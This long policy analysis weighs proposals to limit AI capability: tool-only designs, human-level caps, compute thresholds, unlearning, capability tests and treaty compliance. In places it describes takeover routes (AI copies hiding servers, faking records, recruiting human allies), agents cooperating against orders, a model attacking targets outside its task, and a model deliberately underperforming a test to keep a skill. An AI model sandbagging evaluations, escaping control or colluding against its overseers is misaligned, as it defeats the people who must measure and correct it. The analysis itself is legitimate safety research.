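Defenders of tools reply that whether agents or tools are more profitable depends on the market's rules. Suppose an agent earns its developer $5 million a year more than a tool would, but has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so a developer who had to pay for it would sell the tool. Aguirre hopes strict liability would have this effect.

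Liability works less well on small companies. A developer worth $100 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and the agent still has the higher expected profit. Aguirre therefore wants executives to be personally liable in some cases and judges to be able to halt dangerous projects. He accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters and that regulators would have to take over.

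Drexler argues that people usually want a particular job done, and that a specialised service may do it more cheaply than a general agent. The success of programming agents partly supports him, since users typically give them a task with a definite end. But companies build these agents on general models so that they don't have to train a separate model for each of thousands of jobs. Lower costs can therefore favour narrow products even when the models behind them are general.

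Aguirre also thinks people would lose little by waiting. Doctors and physicists could use tools to speed up their own work, and humanity could build AGI later if somebody found a safe way. He admits that cures would take longer to arrive, which he calls "a real cost", and the loss would not be small for patients who died waiting for one.

Karnofsky had already considered that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of others. He argued that anyone reckless enough to do this would probably ignore any theory of how to make agents safe, so security measures were needed to stop them from launching one. This is a fair answer to researchers who hoped to solve the problem with theory alone. It also means that the safety of his tools depends on controlling the people who have them.

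Aguirre similarly concedes in a footnote that increasing any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan badly, or oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Either restriction would make a model harder to turn into an agent, but also less useful as a tool. Both would rule out Google Maps, for example, which plans a route and tells the driver where to turn.

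## Is a machine no abler than a person safe?

Restricting a machine's role does not limit its intelligence, but Aguirre would limit that too. In *The choice before us*, from Keep the Future Human, he proposes "hard, global limits" to keep AI's general capability at about human level. He accepts that such systems would still carry many risks, but thinks they could be very useful if people designed and managed them well.

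Limiting machines to human ability is appealing because people already know how to live with other people. Even a brilliant criminal has to sleep, works at human speed and needs accomplices, and there is only one of him. A machine with the same ability might have none of these limits.

### Several million copies

Karnofsky made this argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He asked whether AI systems could defeat humanity if they all worked together, setting aside whether they would want to. He assumed only that the systems could do whatever a person can do working remotely from a computer, not that they were superintelligent.

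Karnofsky used a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to assume that such a system would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years. The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. He compared this with the US armed forces, which have less than a hundredth as many people, even with reserves. The copies could also earn money and rent more computers.

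The same calculation works for smaller training runs. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Its hardware then performs about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. If the finished model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, it needs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and a copy producing 10 tokens a second needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second. The hardware could run

5.8 × 10¹⁹ / (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁷, or 29 million copies.

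Ten tokens are seven or eight words, so each copy would write faster than anyone can type.

The real number would be much lower, partly because of memory. If the company's chips were Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, it would have about 145,000 of them, with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Holding 33,000 tokens of text in memory takes 4.3 gigabytes per copy, even for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B. The chips would have room for fewer than 3 million such copies at once. Chips also usually do less useful work per second when generating text than when training, because they spend more time waiting for data.

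The example also assumes a small model for such a large training run. By the 6*ND* rule, a model with 100 billion parameters would have to train on about 830 trillion tokens to use 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whereas Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. A model with ten times as many parameters would be more realistic, and the hardware could then run at most 2.9 million copies.

Even a million competent copies would be several times the size of Google's workforce and close to what Bostrom called a collective superintelligence. But the calculation doesn't show that the copies would be competent. A model that costs this much to train may fall short of human level, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

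Karnofsky compares the danger to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Humans could switch off the servers, so the AI systems would need a "headquarters" where they could run safely. They might recruit human allies to rent one, or fake a company's records so that its servers seemed to be doing their normal work.

His argument depends heavily on the copies cooperating. Some people expect rival AI systems to keep one another in check, and he replies that this won't help if the systems side with each other against humans. He assumed at the start that they would. The attack on Hugging Face shows that large numbers of copies can work together against orders, but some agents refused to join, so copies don't automatically act together.

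### Better than champions at one thing

"Human-level" usually describes an average, so a human-level machine can still be dangerously strong in one field. Suppose testers score a machine in ten fields, with 100 as the level of a competent person. A machine that scores 80 in nine fields and 280 in the tenth has an average of 100. If the tenth field is persuasion or hacking, the average is a poor measure of how safe the machine is.

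Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured this kind of strength in persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

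The researchers gave the human persuaders good reasons to try hard. The debaters, for example, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
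| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

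The models seem to have won mainly through speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed a group of models to the debaters' pace and shortened their messages, they only tied with the coached debaters. The slower models also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones and found the two about equally persuasive.

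These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and neither the models nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations. The experiments also tested persuasion between strangers, by text, with little at stake. Persuading an engineer to give up a password is a different task, though a machine may need to succeed only once. The results still weaken Trazzi and Yampolskiy's assumption that a machine of human intelligence would lack extraordinary powers of persuasion. Yet the same generation of AI systems failed at most of the Center for AI Safety's freelance jobs.

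Hacking may be another uneven skill, but the evidence compares models with people less directly. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. It had also tested the first model to complete tasks that normally require more than ten years of experience. By July 2026, OpenAI's models had solved most of the ExploitGym tasks at least once. These figures show considerable skill, but they don't show that the models are better than people, because they don't include human experts' scores on the same tasks.

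Capping every skill at human level would avoid the problem of averages, but it would also ban pocket calculators. Aguirre wants to keep tools that process data in ways people can't, so he caps only general capability. His limit would therefore need separate tests for the skills that could help a machine take power.

### Losing power without a fight

People could also lose power if machines did human-level work cheaply, even if no machine disobeyed an order. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also serve people because companies and governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight, and so have a reason to keep them educated, healthy and reasonably content.

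About 60% of US economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If machines did most of the work, people would lose the wages they spend, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. To replace an accountant, a machine only needs to be about as good and much cheaper. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists low cost and speed, as well as quality of thought, as advantages that might lead people to hand over most decisions to machines.

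A government's dependence on its citizens would weaken in a similar way. Suppose it gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A strike that halves this work costs it 40% of its revenue. If machines take over most of the work and only 10% of revenue comes from people's work, the same strike costs it 5%. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Machines that reliably followed orders would remove this restraint, and aligning them better with the government's wishes would make the problem worse.

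Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens, uses the same comparison to argue that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so. It goes too far when it claims that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. They are better examples of countries where people live fairly well but have little political say. Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, suggests that strong institutions can survive such income, although its government also depends on its workers.

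People might try to protect themselves by having the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would make people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Culture might also change. Ideas that destroy the communities holding them have tended to die out, but machines could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

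### Who would end up with the power?

Critics doubt that this process would disempower everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that income from machines would go to their owners, who are people, and that governments could tax any income the machines kept. On this view, a few owners and officials are more likely to end up with most of the power. The leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control and, if their AI systems were truthful, would get good advice on how to do it. The author guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

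This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. It is little comfort to someone who has no wages, no shares and no way to pressure the government. Owners may also be less secure than they expect. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who started from a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But a vote has an effect only if officials carry out the result. Politicians might keep formal authority while relying on AI systems to draft, explain and implement the laws.

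Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one leave out conflict. They describe changes that reinforce one another but few that counteract them, as though people would lose their influence without organising to keep it. He expects serious disruption to begin earlier, because people will react to what they think AI is about to do. History strongly supports his objection, but resistance depends on timing, since a strike works best while employers still need the strikers. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), unemployment can rise slowly as AI improves and then spike. Workers who waited for clear evidence of harm might by then have lost most of their bargaining power.

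AI Impacts makes the simpler counterargument that people have not generally lost power by owning software that is far better than they are at some task. This is true of calculators and route planners, but neither could replace workers across most of the economy.

### Limits on speed and copies

In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes capping the computation that goes into a neural network and limiting how fast a whole AI system can run, including any networks connected to it. The proposal does not rely on limiting the ability of each copy. It would restore some of the safety that people have because other people's abilities are limited.

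In the earlier example, a company would need a limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to hold its system to 1,000 copies. Two H100 chips can reach that speed at peak, and the hardware that trained the model runs about 29,000 times as fast. The persuasion experiments suggest that limiting speed also reduces some superhuman skills, although the slowed models still argued as well as coached champions.

A limit of this kind has to treat cooperating systems as a single system. A regulator who checked each agent in OpenAI's July test separately would have missed the size of the group that shared the message board.

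The amount of idle computing power also matters. Karnofsky considers a world where people run only a few human-level systems, and borrows Carl Shulman's description of it as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single system that escaped could copy itself onto hacked or rented computers and use the money it earned to rent more. A limit that applied only to approved systems would not prevent this.

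Preventing gradual disempowerment would require a limit on the total number of copies in the economy, because a million companies with 1,000 copies each would have a billion AI workers in total. A strict limit would keep human labour valuable but give up much of the cheap work that makes AI attractive. Kulveit and colleagues expect restrictions on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, since people have more reason to evade a rule the more they lose by following it.

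### What a regulator would have to measure

To enforce a limit on speed, a regulator would need a way to count computation. Keep the Future Human proposes counting every calculation that could have changed a model's output, including those used to train the model and prepare its data. If the model used another model's output, the count would include that model's computation too, and continue backwards until it reached something a person had significantly changed. For example, if one agent wrote a report from another agent's research, the count for the report would include the computation used to do the research.

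Operations are only a rough guide to how much work a system does. The regulator would also need to know how many copies run at once, for how long, and how many hours of skilled human work each hour of machine time replaces. Tests of dangerous skills would have to specify which people the machine is competing with and how fast it may run. In the persuasion experiments, the models were far more persuasive than ordinary people when run at full speed and level with coached debaters when slowed down, so whether they count as "human-level" depends on the test.

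Detecting gradual disempowerment would require measuring society as well as machines. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the number of major corporate decisions AI systems make, the amount of money they spend without supervision, and their role in courts, policymaking and security forces. Labour's share of US output has stayed near 60% for more than a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. Nobody knows how far it could fall before people lost the power to reverse the decline.

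## Does a cap on capability hold as technology improves?

Most proposals for a global cap limit computation. But engineers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. How long the cap remains useful depends on how fast these gains come and how much a model can improve after its main training.

### Where the line would go

Aguirre would cap the total computation behind any AI output, including training, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and its speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. In March 2025, he wrote that no existing model had used that much computation in total. A system running at the maximum speed would reach the total limit in about 116 days, so the two limits together allow roughly one very large training run. Developers would also have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

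He wants governments to set these limits by law and chips to help enforce them. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, so a few firms could build the rules into nearly all the hardware. A chip could be designed not to connect to chips outside an approved list, or to stop working when its licence for a certain number of operations runs out. Its response time could also help to prove its location. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a coded message within two milliseconds must be within 300 km of the sender.

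The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Nobody could train another model on that scale, but people could keep using existing ones.

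The treaty would also require anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their peak speed, they perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. Breaking the ban in secret would therefore take a long time or require many more chips.

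The limits are so far apart partly because they serve different purposes. Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway superintelligence. He accepts that a limit on computation will not prevent AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the limit is quite low, so he adds liability and licensing. His speed limit would allow up to 50 million copies of the 100-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, if there were enough memory for them. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. They admit that nobody knows how much computation that would take, so they chose a low limit.

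The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold doesn't limit how large a model can be, so a developer who meets these requirements may train one a hundred times larger.

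OpenAI restricted access to GPT-6 Astra instead of limiting its ability. In September 2026 it classed Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, then began releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and that only a small group of testers can use the strongest functions. OpenAI can lift or tighten these restrictions at any time, and the model still has the ability. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

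### The same ability for less computation

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This means efficiency rose almost threefold a year, which is the figure Scher and colleagues use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) put the results of many different tests on a single scale and estimated a rise of about sixfold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the treaty, published a quick analysis called *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

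The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest is about how well models predict text. The highest is about how few resources later developers need to match a score already reached, by any means, including learning from a stronger model's answers. The highest estimate is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but it is also the least certain of the three.

If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that needs *k* times the cap today will fit under the cap after

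*t* = ln *k* / ln *r* years.

| Yearly fall in computation | Ability that needs 10 times the cap | Ability that needs 1,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.7 years |

The last column also applies to the gap between the two proposals, so in two to six years, a model that would use Aguirre's whole allowance today could be trained within MIRI's limit. Aguirre acknowledges the problem. He cites a finding that the computation needed for image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, and writes that if the most capable systems improved as quickly, a limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

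There is some evidence that a low cap would last longer than the table suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested many of the past decade's improvements on small models and could account for only a small part of the savings in computation that others had estimated. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which saves more computation the larger the model is. They concluded that small models had improved much more slowly than people thought. This somewhat supports MIRI's number over Aguirre's, though it doesn't cover what a small model can learn from a large one.

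A cap on training compute also slows progress, even as more efficient training weakens the cap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has estimated that leading developers multiply their training compute by four to five each year. If training also becomes three times as efficient each year, the combined effect is like using about 13 times as much compute. A developer at the cap would get only the threefold gain, and would need about 2.4 years to make what used to be one year's progress. Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a cap, because researchers use large experiments to learn which new methods work.

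### Faster progress at Anthropic

These estimates mostly describe a period when people did nearly all the research. In November 2026 METR published part of its 11-week review of Anthropic's private data. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own index of test scores the rate had risen 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

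METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up in AI progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very rough estimate that 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research. This is a problem for a cap on compute, because the cap doesn't limit the part of progress that has sped up.

A doubling in overall progress can more than double the speed at which a cap erodes. Suppose that half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from more computation and half from better methods, which cut the computation needed threefold each year. If total progress doubles and the contribution from computation stays the same, better methods must contribute three times as much as before. The computation needed would then fall 27-fold (3³) each year, and an ability that now needs ten times the computation the cap allows would fit under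 it in about eight months. The equal split is only an assumption, and some of the rise in test scores may come from models that reason for longer.

The finding has several weaknesses. Infobae notes that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

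Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The explanation suits Anthropic commercially but is also plausible. A cap would last longer if the most efficient methods stayed inside one company.

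Anthropic's own safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. The threshold triggers precautions and does not cap anything, but the company's attempts to apply it show how hard a limit on capability would be to read:

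- In August Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the threshold.
- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
- On 9 November the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 said that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, but was uncertain.
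- On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both November statements can be true.

At the end of the month the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed a delay in training (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A delay to pretraining holds back the most expensive stage of development, but models can also improve a great deal in the stages that follow.

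### Gains after training

Scores on several difficult tests rose sharply in 2025 without much larger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from over 100 fields. The best systems answered about 5% correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. Developers got much of this improvement by using reinforcement learning to make models reason better.

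In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues studied published techniques for improving models, such as letting a model use a web browser or having it write several answers and choose one. They estimated how much more training compute would have raised the score as much as each technique did. Most techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while any extra training they required typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A model trained with exactly the compute a cap allows could therefore perform some tasks as well as a model trained with five or twenty times as much. The gains apply to different tasks, so a developer can't multiply them together.

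Extra reasoning is hard to restrict with a limit on total computation. The 100,000 tokens of reasoning in the earlier example took about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one part in 50 billion of Aguirre's limit. His speed limit is more relevant because it restricts how much reasoning a system can do at once, but at 10²⁰ FLOP per second it still allows 5,000 replies with that much reasoning every second.

A model can also learn from a stronger one. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple Test-Time Scaling*, trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from one of Google's models. The trained model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when they made it reason for longer. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, as many as MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep without monitoring. The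 training used roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring would begin.

The experiment relied on two models that already existed, and training the 32-billion-parameter one had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If governments had imposed the treaty before anyone built such models, the experiment would have had a weaker model to start from and no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek's work on R1 suggests how much the stronger model matters. A 32-billion-parameter model that learned from R1 scored 73% on the same examination, while one that DeepSeek improved with large-scale reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. Each strong model released before a cap on training therefore makes the cap less effective.

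A cap is especially hard to maintain on open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI (2025) found that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about three months, in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Epoch AI, 2025) found that a single gaming card could run models about as good as the best of 6 to 12 months before. Both comparisons use test scores, which may overstate how capable smaller models are, and the lag could grow if companies stopped publishing weights. If the lag stays short, a government that wants to stop a capability from spreading has less than a year to act after it first appears.

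### Does removed knowledge stay removed?

A developer could let a model grow more capable and keep only dangerous knowledge out of it. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering such material out before training worked fairly well, and the knowledge was hard to put back. Filtering requires the developer to know what to leave out before paying for training. Removing knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call "unlearning", would be more convenient.

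Unlearning often seems to hide knowledge instead of deleting it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger studied models that did badly on questions about facts that unlearning was meant to remove. With access to the weights, Deeb and Roger could recover 88% of the models' original accuracy. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues also found that people with access to the weights could easily undo the best unlearning methods.

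These results matter most for open-weight models, since anyone can alter them. A company that keeps the weights private can still stop ordinary customers from reaching the hidden knowledge, unless someone steals the model. Removal also works better for facts than for general skills. A developer might delete a recipe for a toxin, but a model that writes and repairs software well already has much of the skill required to attack it.

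### What a test can miss

Regulators could also cap ability directly, by testing models and banning those that score too high. Engineers do something similar with bridges and aircraft, but they start from a design that specifies how each part should behave. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this approach doesn't carry over to AI. Developers find out what a model can do only after they have trained it, and its behaviour changes with the wording of a request, further training and the software around it. If a company builds its product on another firm's model, the supplier may also change the model without notice.

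A test of hacking skill can establish that a model can hack, but not that it can't, because a model that fails may succeed on other tasks or with different instructions or tools. Someone who tested the model in Muennighoff's experiment an hour too early would have recorded a score of 27%, without learning that it was close to reaching 50%.

A model that fails every test of a dangerous task may still be able to do it. If it fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, because a model with that rate would fail all 300 attempts about 5% of the time. At 1%, a million attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, which is doubtful if users have better tools or more time than the testers.

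A model may also do badly on a test on purpose. Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, looked for this in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models an arithmetic test and a document describing what would happen afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% of the questions right when the document gave it a reason to do well, but 34% when the document said that a high score would lead its developers to remove its skill at arithmetic. Arithmetic is harmless, but a cap on dangerous skills would create the same incentive to underperform.

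Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, among the limitations of its assessment, that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes and may recognise tests more often than it thinks. Testers are less likely to underestimate a model if they give it good tools, train it further on the skill being tested and try hard to make it succeed. Setting the cap well below the dangerous level would also leave a margin for error, but a wide margin would ban many harmless models, and nobody knows how wide it has to be.

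### Keeping the cap tight

If improving technology makes a cap less effective, the obvious remedy is to keep lowering it. Aguirre and MIRI both allow for changes to their limits. If efficiency improves threefold each year, MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, a single chip would be too many. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them may be impossible and would in any case be morally undesirable.

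Lawmakers who set a schedule for lowering the limit would also have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. If the limit falls to a third of its previous level each year while efficiency improves sixfold, developers can still do twice as much each year. If efficiency improves more slowly than lawmakers expected, the law bans useful models unnecessarily. Lowering the limit on new training also does not affect models that people already have.

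Sara Hooker thinks computation is the wrong thing to measure. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), written while she ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, she argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. For example, she says that much smaller models from 2024, including Meta's Llama 3 8B, outperform Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023. By the 6*ND* rule, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and Llama about 7 × 10²³, so MIRI's treaty would have banned the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Falcon made unusually poor use of its computation, so this comparison overstates how unreliable the measure is, but a regulator would have to deal with unusual models too.

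Hooker suggested thresholds that move with the field, for example by singling out the models that use the most computation in a given year, combined with other measures of risk. A moving threshold would keep up with progress, but it could not cap capability, because it would single out each year's largest models however capable all models had become.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) agree that computation is an imperfect measure of risk, but defend a more limited use of it in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, outsiders can verify it, and it correlates with ability. They would use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Tests and risk assessments would then help decide what restrictions a model needs. This is a sensible use of a regulator's time and resembles the EU's approach. Its main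 weakness is that a small but dangerous model could pass through the filter untested. The models it catches would face tests with all the problems described above, and the approach would limit capability only if governments were willing to ban a model because of the results.

Restricting research would address the cause of the cap's erosion. Scher and colleagues consider this necessary because progress can come in sudden jumps as well as steady gains. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and another such invention might arrive with little warning. A different approach to AI might need far less computation than neural networks. Their treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on specific uses such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands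 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would check on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and inspectors would make sure that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research has serious drawbacks. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. Society would also lose the benefits of that research. Scher and colleagues argue that racing to build superintelligence carries more risk, including more risk of authoritarian rule. Readers who think a takeover is unlikely will not find that comparison persuasive. According to thezvi, Christiano has called for a narrower measure, in which the leading companies would pause work on better algorithms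 until their security and alignment are good enough to continue.

Both proposals assume that people do the research. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could automate much of AI development, governments would need to control inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. In November 2025 they believed their treaty would be enough if countries adopted it immediately. A year later METR found that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic, though mainly by assisting human researchers. Inspectors who relied on interviewing researchers could still question those people, but they would increasingly need to know what the company's existing models were working on.

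## Will companies and states keep to a cap?

Even a well-measured cap would fail if the companies and countries under it could gain more by breaking it. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2022) considers security competition between great powers one of the hardest dynamics to govern, and warns that it can create extreme risks. Companies compete similarly for customers and investors, even when their leaders say they would like to slow down.

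### A game with two players

Suppose two developers, A and B, which might be companies or countries, can each keep to a cap or break it. In each cell of the table, the first number is how good the outcome is for A and the second is how good it is for B.

| | B keeps the cap | B breaks the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the cap | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A breaks the cap | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Both prefer mutual restraint to a race. But if B keeps the cap, A gets 4 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the cap, A gets 1 point by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. B reasons the same way, so both break the cap and end up with 1 point each.

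A penalty can change the result. If an inspector catches a cheat with probability *p* and fines it *F* points, a cheat loses *pF* points on average. Cheating never gains A more than 1 point, so A does better by keeping the cap whenever *pF* is greater than 1. A fine of 5 points works if the inspector catches more than one cheat in five, while a fine of 2 works only if the inspector catches more than half.

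Inspections can also work without fines if the developers face the same choice every month. Suppose A cheats, B notices after *n* months, and B then abandons the cap for good. A gets 4 points a month until B notices and 1 a month afterwards, instead of 3 a month throughout. Let *δ* be the chance that the contest continues from one month to the next. A does at least as well by keeping the cap if *δⁿ* ≥ 1/3. B can therefore take up to ten months to notice when *δ* is 0.9, but only three when it is 0.7. The threat of retaliation may not deter A if it expects cheating to win the race outright, because there may then be no later months in which B could retaliate.

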